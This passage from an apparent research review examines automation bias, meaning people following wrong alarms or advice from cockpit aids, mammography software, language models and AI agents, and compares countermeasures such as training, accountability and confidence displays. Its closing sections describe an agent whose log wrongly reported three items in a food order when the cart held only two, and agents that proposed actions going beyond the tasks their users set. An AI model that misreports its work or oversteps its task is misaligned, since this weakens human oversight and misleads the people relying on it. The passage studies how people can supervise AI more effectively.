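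| Change | If people fail to look | If they misread or discount what they see | If they rely on the aid reasonably |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second person | Fewer errors, unless each leaves the checking to the other | Little change, if both judge the evidence alike | Fewer errors, if sharing the work makes checks cheaper |
| An order or prompt to verify | Fewer errors, if people obey it | More checking, similar errors | Little change, since checks are no more worthwhile than before |
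| Teaching people about the errors | Fewer omission and commission errors | Fewer commission errors | Fewer errors, if people now expect more wrong advice |
| Accountability | Fewer errors | Fewer errors, if people weigh evidence more carefully | Fewer errors, because a mistake now costs more |
| Showing the aid's confidence | Fewer errors, if low confidence prompts a check | Fewer errors, if low confidence weakens the first belief | Fewer errors |
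| Loss of sleep | More errors, if tiredness leaves less attention for checks | No clear prediction | More errors, if checks take more effort |

If the errors came from a simple preference for action, most of these changes would do little to reduce them, because the supervisor would still face an alarm that calls for a response.

### A second person, an order to check, and a lesson

Skitka's second experiment tested the first three changes together. Forty-eight students working alone and 48 pairs flew four W/PANES trials, in which the aid gave six false directives and failed to announce six events. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the screen while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

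A third of these crews were told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map. Another third were told that they must check every directive. The last third were given the same order and were also taught that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

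The crews followed an average of 3.25 of the six false directives. Neither a second person nor the prompt made a significant difference, but training did. Crews given the standard training followed 3.84, those told to check followed 3.31, and those taught about the errors followed 2.59.

The effect of training is less certain than the report suggests. Skitka gives F = 12.80, where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The means and standard deviations in the same report, with 32 crews in each group, imply a much smaller value:

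between groups: 32 × [(3.84 − 3.25)² + (3.31 − 3.25)² + (2.59 − 3.25)²] ÷ 2 ≈ 12.6

within groups: (1.61² + 2.12² + 1.72²) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.35

F ≈ 12.6 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 3.8

The printed 12.80 is so close to the first of these figures that it may be the between-group variation, entered by mistake in place of F. An F of 3.8 is still significant, since chance would produce an F that large about 3 percent of the time. But these figures do not support Skitka's further claim that the lesson worked significantly better than the order alone. With a difference of 0.72 errors, the lesson's true effect relative to the order could be anything from a slight disadvantage to a benefit of about 1.6 errors. The order may also have helped a little by itself.

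The result for pairs is more informative. Crews followed about 54 percent of the false directives. If two students had checked independently, each as well as a student working alone, both would have missed a conflict only about 29 percent of the time. If they had also spoken up whenever either saw a conflict, pairs would have made about 1.8 errors instead of 3.25, a difference that an experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected.

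The partners therefore did not act as two independent checks. The withdrawn-attention explanation can account for this if each relied on the other to look, or if the multiplication problems kept the second student too busy. The discounting explanation needs no extra assumption, because two people who both see the conflict and both favour the aid will make the same mistake as one. This slightly supports discounting, but the students knew that the gauges were always right, so it is hard to see why both would favour the aid.

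The failure of the "Verify" prompt also fits either explanation. The students may have checked and been misled anyway, or they may have stopped noticing a word that appeared with every directive, right or wrong. Skitka did not record where they looked. A prompt that appeared only with doubtful directives would be a fairer test, but the aid would need a way to identify them.

Learning about the errors did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all the crews. A 1998 conference abstract on this research reports that training did reduce them. The abstract is probably mistaken, because Skitka's full report gives the group means for commission errors, and the 2000 article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick matches the report.

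Skitka concluded that both kinds of error come from the same lapse of vigilance. If so, a lesson that made students more vigilant should have reduced both, especially as it included an instruction to monitor the instruments even when the aid was silent. But the lesson reduced only commission errors. One explanation is that a directive prompts the student to check the instruments, while silence does not. Another is that the lesson made students more willing to defy the aid, which would help only when the aid had given a directive. The students had also learned which mistake the experimenters were interested in, and may have expected false directives for that reason.

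### Having to answer for one's decisions

People might be more careful with an aid if they expect to have to explain their decisions afterwards. In 1996, Mosier and colleagues summarised two experiments on this idea, one with students and one with the professional pilots from the false fire study. In both groups, those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

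But the researchers' attempt to make the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their errors. The pilots who felt accountable may already have been more careful, or may have felt accountable because they had been checking. Professional pilots are also already accountable for their decisions at work, so a researcher's instruction may add little.

In a larger experiment with 181 people, also published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did find an effect of the instruction. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that making people in this experiment responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias.

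Accountability may simply make people try harder. They might look at more gauges, think more carefully about each one, or both, so fewer errors would not show whether the problem had been too little checking or too little thought. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe accountability as pressure to do both, to "attend to more information" and to integrate it "in more complicated ways" (quoted in Wilkins, 2019, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*).

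Wilkins cites experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which involved no automation, in which people who were held accountable gave less weight to the first information they received. In a cockpit, that first information is often the alarm. Accountability could therefore reduce commission errors by weakening the pilot's first belief, even if the pilot looked at no more instruments.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but not if they were accountable. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would be wrong 40 percent of the time with the less reliable aid and 20 percent of the time with the other. The accountable students' errors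 did not depend on the aid's reliability, so they were probably relying more on their own search of the display. They may have searched harder, or searched as before but trusted the aid less.

Wilkins noticed that experimenters had been present as authority figures in earlier studies, which might have made people more obedient. In Wilkins's test, 40 people played a game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the scores of the player and the automated partner, but not in any of the six measures of workload.

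If accountability works by raising effort, the people who expected an interview should have found the game more demanding. The groups did not differ in this, but with only 20 people in each, that is weak evidence against the view. Those who expected an interview also did not rate themselves as significantly better prepared to justify their decisions, so they may not have felt more accountable at all. The other group's belief that nothing counted could have made them careless, and that could have produced the difference in performance. Because the automated partner gave no false alarms, the game could not measure how accountability affects commission errors.

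### Warning people about errors or reminding them of their duty

Kupfer and colleagues had participants use an AI dashboard to choose job applicants for the next stage of selection. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision.

The participants who heard about possible errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but those who heard about their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more thoroughly also made better choices of applicants, but this was a correlation, and more capable participants may have done both.

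These results suggest that people check when they have reason to expect an error. That fits reasonable reliance well, because a check is worth more when an error is more likely, and a reminder of duty doesn't change its value. It fits less well with the idea that people stop checking mainly because they have handed responsibility to the aid. If that were the main cause, handing the responsibility back should have helped.

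But a sentence about responsibility may be too weak to test this. Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to someone else. Participants in Kupfer and colleagues' study read that the decision was theirs, which they may already have assumed.

Many students in the AutoCAMS experiments accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis even though they had been warned. People seem to learn more from an actual failure than from a warning.

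### Showing how sure the aid is

A supervisor cannot tell from a general warning which piece of advice to doubt. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a display that provided this information. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

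The pilots who saw the updates stalled significantly less often. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working.

The reasonable-reliance explanation predicts this result most directly. Pilots who know only that an aid is right 70 percent of the time have to treat all of its advice alike, but seeing its confidence lets them follow the good advice and question the rest. The result is also evidence against a fixed deference to machines, since the pilots readily changed how they used the aid when they had better information about it.

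In the reversals, pilots abandoned a course of action they had already begun. According to the confirmation bias account, committing to an action in this way should make contrary evidence harder to accept. Perhaps low confidence kept the pilots from committing fully, so they noticed when the aircraft did not respond as they expected.

But pilots could have avoided some stalls without looking at any other evidence. Suppose that ice can be only on the wing or on the tail, and the aid reports tail ice with 40 percent confidence. A pilot who treats the problem as wing ice will be right 60 percent of the time while still relying entirely on the aid. To separate this strategy from checking other evidence, an experimenter could include cases in which the aid was confident and wrong. Pilots who had learned to check should catch some of those errors, while pilots who followed the confidence display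 should do no better than before.

An aid can also give less advice. In the earlier icing experiment, wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only showed where the ice was. In AutoCAMS, however, students accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often whether the aid only named the fault or also carried out the response. The results may differ because of what each aid left the person to work out. A pilot who knows where the ice is must still decide how to fly the aircraft, while a student who accepts a diagnosis in AutoCAMS only has to order the matching repair.

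### Students who had been awake for 20 hours

In a further AutoCAMS experiment, commission errors were less common when people were tired. They should have been more common if people skip checks because they have too little attention to spare. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session during the day and one between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half of the students had the night session first. The aid correctly diagnosed 36 faults over the two sessions before giving a single wrong diagnosis near the end of the second.

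Seven of the 16 students given this wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 given it at night. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about one time in 27.

The tired students' behavior reflected more than suspicion of the aid. They also checked its correct diagnoses more thoroughly, opening 97 percent of the necessary readings at night compared with 92 percent during the day, and took about three seconds longer. They reported more effort and responded more slowly to one of their secondary tasks. The researchers concluded that the students knew they were impaired and compensated by moving attention from less important work to the main task.

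Students who had been awake all night checked the aid more carefully, which is hard to explain if supervisors skip checks because their attention has run out. It fits better with the idea that people who feel alert take shortcuts they could avoid. It is also some evidence against the suggestion that pilots follow false alarms out of self-doubt, since these students had good reason to doubt themselves and still did not defer to the aid.

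The daytime errors provide some of the best evidence for withdrawn attention. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5 percent of the readings needed to check it, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. The seven had also checked less on the earlier, correct diagnoses, and their checking declined over the session. By contrast, in the first AutoCAMS experiment with a strict verification score, most of the students who erred had made every necessary check. The 61.5 percent average could still include one or two students who opened every necessary reading, so looking without seeing may have caused some of the daytime errors too.

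The difference in errors between day and night could come partly from the order of the sessions. The wrong diagnosis always came in the second session, so every student who met it during the day had already worked a night session, and vice versa. A student who had struggled through the first session at 4 a.m. may have found the second one easy and relaxed. Students also had a reason to keep clicking on readings at night, since it helps a person stay awake. In a job with more competing tasks, tired supervisors might have no effort to spare for checking.

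### Making checks quicker

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that attempts to reduce these errors, including those focused on verification, had little success. One reason may be that most of them called for more checking without making it easier.

If people rely on an aid reasonably, the time a check takes should strongly affect whether they make it. Suppose again that accepting a wrong diagnosis wastes 60 seconds. A 15-second check is worthwhile only if the aid is wrong more than 25 percent of the time, while a three-second check is worthwhile if the aid is wrong more than 5 percent of the time. If the aid is wrong in 6 percent of cases, a sensible person would skip the slow check and make the quick one. An order to verify does not change this calculation unless disobeying it has consequences.

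Quicker checks should also reduce errors if the cause is withdrawn attention, but not if it is discounting, because people who discount a contrary cue have already seen it. Changing how long a check takes could therefore distinguish discounting from the other two explanations.

The evidence so far is thin. Checking a gauge in W/PANES takes only a glance at another part of the screen, yet crews that had learned about commission errors still made them on 43 percent of occasions. Making a check quick is evidently not enough to prevent errors, although even a glance takes the student's eyes off the drifting circle. Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much their dashboard summarised the data on applicants. People with the more condensed version spent less time on the part that showed the summary, and the researchers recommend giving users less condensed data. But a more condensed summary is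 faster to read, so people may have spent less time on it without checking less carefully.

The 2026 article *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* treats ease of checking as a matter of design. An interface can encourage people to accept its output by default or help them verify it. The article also describes an experiment in which clinicians working with an AI system became more confident and found their cases easier, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Since a check that feels easier is not necessarily better, a test of a new design should count errors instead of asking users how they felt.

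### Which results separate the explanations

The most successful countermeasures are the least useful for telling the explanations apart. Holding people accountable, teaching them about errors and displaying the aid's confidence could each lead people to look at more of the evidence, weigh it differently or revise their view of the aid. The success of these measures shows that commission errors are not inevitable, but it supports every explanation about equally, except perhaps a simple preference for action.

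The less expected results are more useful for identifying the cause. The tired students checked more, which is evidence against a simple shortage of attention. The students who erred by day made incomplete checks, which supports withdrawn attention in a broader sense. Because a lesson did not reduce omission errors, omission and commission errors are less likely to have a single cause. A warning and a reminder of duty had different effects, which lends some support to the explanation of reasonable reliance. None of these results shows that people discounted a contrary cue they had understood.

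A better test would repeat Skitka's three kinds of training in AutoCAMS, where the researchers could see which readings each student opened. If the lesson worked by making students check more, those who received it should open more of the necessary readings, and students who opened them all should err equally often whatever their training. If it changed how students read or weighed the evidence, it should reduce errors even among those who opened all the necessary readings. Only five of the 88 students in the earlier AutoCAMS experiment erred after opening them all, so a useful comparison would need several hundred students.

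## Wrong advice from medical software and language models

In a cockpit or a simulated life-support system, the cue that contradicts an alarm is separate from the alarm, so a supervisor can fail to look at it. Medical software often lacks that separation. When a program marks a spot on a breast X-ray as suspicious, the evidence against the mark is in the spot itself, so anyone who follows a false mark has very probably looked at that evidence. Language models differ again because they also give reasons for their diagnoses.

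### Marks on breast X-rays

Breast-screening software of this kind is called computer-aided detection (CAD), and the clinicians who decide whether to call a woman back for further tests are known as readers. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers 60 cases with the software's marks. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers had chosen the cases so that the software missed 20 of the cancers. The readers detected so few cancers that the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without the software. The table shows how often each group decided correctly.

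| Type of case | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, false marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Missing marks from the software seem to have caused many omission errors, but its false marks did not cause commission errors. Readers who used the software needlessly called back 8 percent of the healthy women it had falsely marked, compared with 13 percent for readers without it.

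The researchers could not assign readers at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Readers with the software called back fewer women of every type, including those whose cancer it had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to call anyone back. That reluctance would explain about nine points of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers. It could also have hidden a commission effect, but probably only a very small one, because the gap between the groups was almost the same for healthy women with and without false marks.

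Readers also had good reason to ignore the marks. In earlier evaluations the software placed about two marks on each case, so most had to be false.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, examined what readers had noted on each X-ray and found that the software's false marks had a modest effect. They used 2,889 reports from a trial in which 50 readers had judged the same cases with and without the software. A false mark made readers 12.3 percentage points more likely to note the marked area, but only 4.9 points more likely to rate it as suspicious. In most of the additional cases, then, readers noted the area but judged it probably harmless.

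The false marks did not increase how often readers called a woman back because of a harmless area instead of the cancer. This happened 196 times with the software and 196 times without it. However, all the women in this analysis had cancer, so it cannot show whether false marks lead to needless tests for healthy women.

Confirmation bias could explain the 4.9 points, if the mark made a harmless feature look worse. Alberdi and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility: the software makes readers examine features they would otherwise overlook, and they misjudge some of these without any bias in the software's favour. Withdrawn attention is a poor explanation, since a mark draws attention to an area.

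### Software that rates the whole image

When a system rates every image, each of its mistakes is a wrong recommendation that a reader can follow. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that simulated such a system. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

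Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly. If those rates held across the last 40 mammograms, the very experienced radiologists were right about 71 percent of the time and the inexperienced ones about 62 percent, while copying every suggestion would have scored 70 percent. Nobody rated the images without suggestions, so some of the errors may have come from difficult images.

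The difference from the 2004 study is consistent with people reasonably basing their reliance on how accurate the software had been for them. Readers in the 2004 study had learned that most CAD marks were false, while Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

Experience also protected readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), which tested false marks on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, so one or two unusually careful people could have produced much of this difference. Still, both studies count against Mosier's suggestion that experience makes people more likely to see what they expect.

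None of these results shows where people looked or what they thought they saw. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) at least reports why trainee radiologists changed their ratings after seeing an AI system's output. They gave two reasons about equally often: the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, or they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. The trainees gave these explanations afterwards, but their answers suggest that people follow the same software for different reasons on different images.

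Warnings may help if they are strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) found that simply telling people about the drawbacks of CAD did not change how much its errors misled them, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced how much they were misled. This might explain why so many students in the AutoCAMS experiments, who received only mild warnings, were willing to accept a wrong diagnosis.

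*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which software misread electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received the model's unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had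 planted errors for three of the six cases.

Physicians given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others, a gap of 18.3 points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so the wrong advice may have lowered accuracy by about 37 points on those cases, if the groups did equally well on the rest.

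The trial compared good advice with bad advice. Physicians with no advice might also have scored below 90.5 percent, so the trial does not show how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from losing useful help. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes a study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

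The trial scored the physicians' finished answers, so its outcomes cannot separate withdrawn attention from confirmation bias. A physician who skimmed the case and copied the recommendation would score much like one who read every symptom and fitted it to the wrong diagnosis. The scores did include the evidence physicians gave for and against each diagnosis, and analyzing that evidence separately could help distinguish the two. Physicians who followed the advice despite listing a symptom that contradicted it would have discounted a cue they had noticed.

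Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a countermeasure with 72 physicians with AI training. There were again six cases, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers based the ratings on the average judgement of three other language models. Physicians with this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

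The physicians may have scored higher without checking anything themselves, because they could simply reject advice with a red light, as with the confidence display in the icing simulator. They would then be relying on three other models instead of one. This may work better for planted errors than for natural ones, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted but may share the mistakes that a language model makes on its own.

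The people who benefit most from good advice may also be the most harmed by bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), language models' suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that improvement.

### When the aid supplies its own evidence

Unlike a fire alarm, a language model can list findings to support its diagnosis, including false ones. A physician who later remembers a false finding may be accurately recalling what the model wrote but mistaking it for something seen on the patient's scan.

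This differs from the pilots' phantom memories, in which they recalled signs of fire that the alarm had not mentioned. Chatbots can plant false details in people's memories, so researchers studying phantom memories with a language model would have to exclude every detail the model had supplied. They could also compare what people recall after a full explanation with what they recall after a diagnosis alone. False findings that people recalled in both cases would be more likely to come from their own expectations.

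False reasons also make it harder to say that someone has discounted the evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a person who used an AI agent to order food through a web browser. The person believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, although the cart in the browser contained only two. The log's false cue made looking at the cart seem unnecessary, so the person did not knowingly discount what the cart showed.

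On the other hand, an explanation gives people specific claims to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI, and the others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats. The advice included the model's own errors, and none were planted. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's when the model was wrong.

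| Format of the advice | Model's accuracy | Match when its explanation was also wrong | Match when its explanation was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 30.6% | 25.0% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% | No such cases |

The list of five possible diagnoses misled radiologists most. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians stop considering other diagnoses because the list looks complete. A radiologist could study the scan carefully and weigh all five fairly without thinking of the right one, so neither withdrawn attention nor confirmation bias quite describes this effect.

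Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, at 12.2 points above those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues think this is because the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. The table supports that claim only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little or no explanation. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0 percent) than when it was right (90.8 percent), which suggests that they were not testing each step.

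The model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and these cases were not always the same across formats, so a few difficult cases could have affected the comparison. When the researchers considered only cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They did not record which parts of the scans or explanations the radiologists examined.

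### Supervising AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks themselves, and the supervisor approves their actions or judges the finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three 12-person studies of an agent that searches the web and fills in forms. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

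In the later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. People detected the fewest errors when they saw a summary that emphasised the process, compared with the two other summaries tested. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

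Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied how people approve an AI agent's actions in advance. In a simulated day, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks they had given it. People who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of those that went beyond the tasks, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

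A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had not approved by itself, including all seven that went too far. They approved those seven 46 percent of the time. A third group first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions that went too far, they approved 67 percent. Yan recruited some of this group separately, and people who had forbidden a type of action never saw requests for it, so the higher rate may partly reflect who was answering.

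Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In the group that decided on everything, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, but only 21 percent let it announce publicly that they were travelling. People were therefore considering the consequences rather than always deferring to the agent or simply preferring action. Yan measured how long people took, but not whether they looked back at the task they had assigned.

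*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about checking. Thirty-six people who knew Python used an agent to write short programs. Some programs contained a defect that the built-in tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A participant could find the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, or by reading the code.

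Participants failed to correct 43 of 71 such defects. To see how far each attempt had got, the researchers combined logs of participants' actions with their messages to the agent and the tests they wrote.

| Where the attempt stopped | Defects left uncorrected |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
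| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to correct it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, participants never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. This resembles withdrawn attention, although they had done more than the compulsory tests in 28 of those cases. Students using AutoCAMS knew which readings could confirm a diagnosis, while these participants had to work out what might be wrong and invent a test for it. Skill therefore mattered as well as effort. Advanced programmers corrected 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, although the groups had only seven and six people.

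The general checks are also consistent with selective search, a form of confirmation bias, because a programmer who reruns the supplied example can be fairly sure it will work. But rerunning that example is also the easiest test, so programmers might choose it to save effort.

In the five cases where participants encountered evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, they may have looked at the evidence without noticing it or interpreted it in a biased way. The researchers recorded eye movements with smart glasses but analysed general measures such as fixations per minute. These measures did not reliably distinguish success from failure, and they do not show whether a participant looked at the faulty line or the result that revealed the defect.

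Participants were usually confident even when they left a defect in place, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures. But they seemed partly aware of having checked less, since they rated their thoroughness at 3.49 out of five on average when they failed and 4.14 when they succeeded. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the programs they failed to correct and 10.8 minutes on those they corrected, though some of the extra time must have gone into the correction.

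A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's previous program had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had written one correct program since the failure. Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop would predict such a decline, although one success seems very little to undo the effect of a failure. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, none of the students who had seen an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones. The sudden decline from 12 of 24 to 1 of 11 may be partly chance, because the 11 cases came from only six people.
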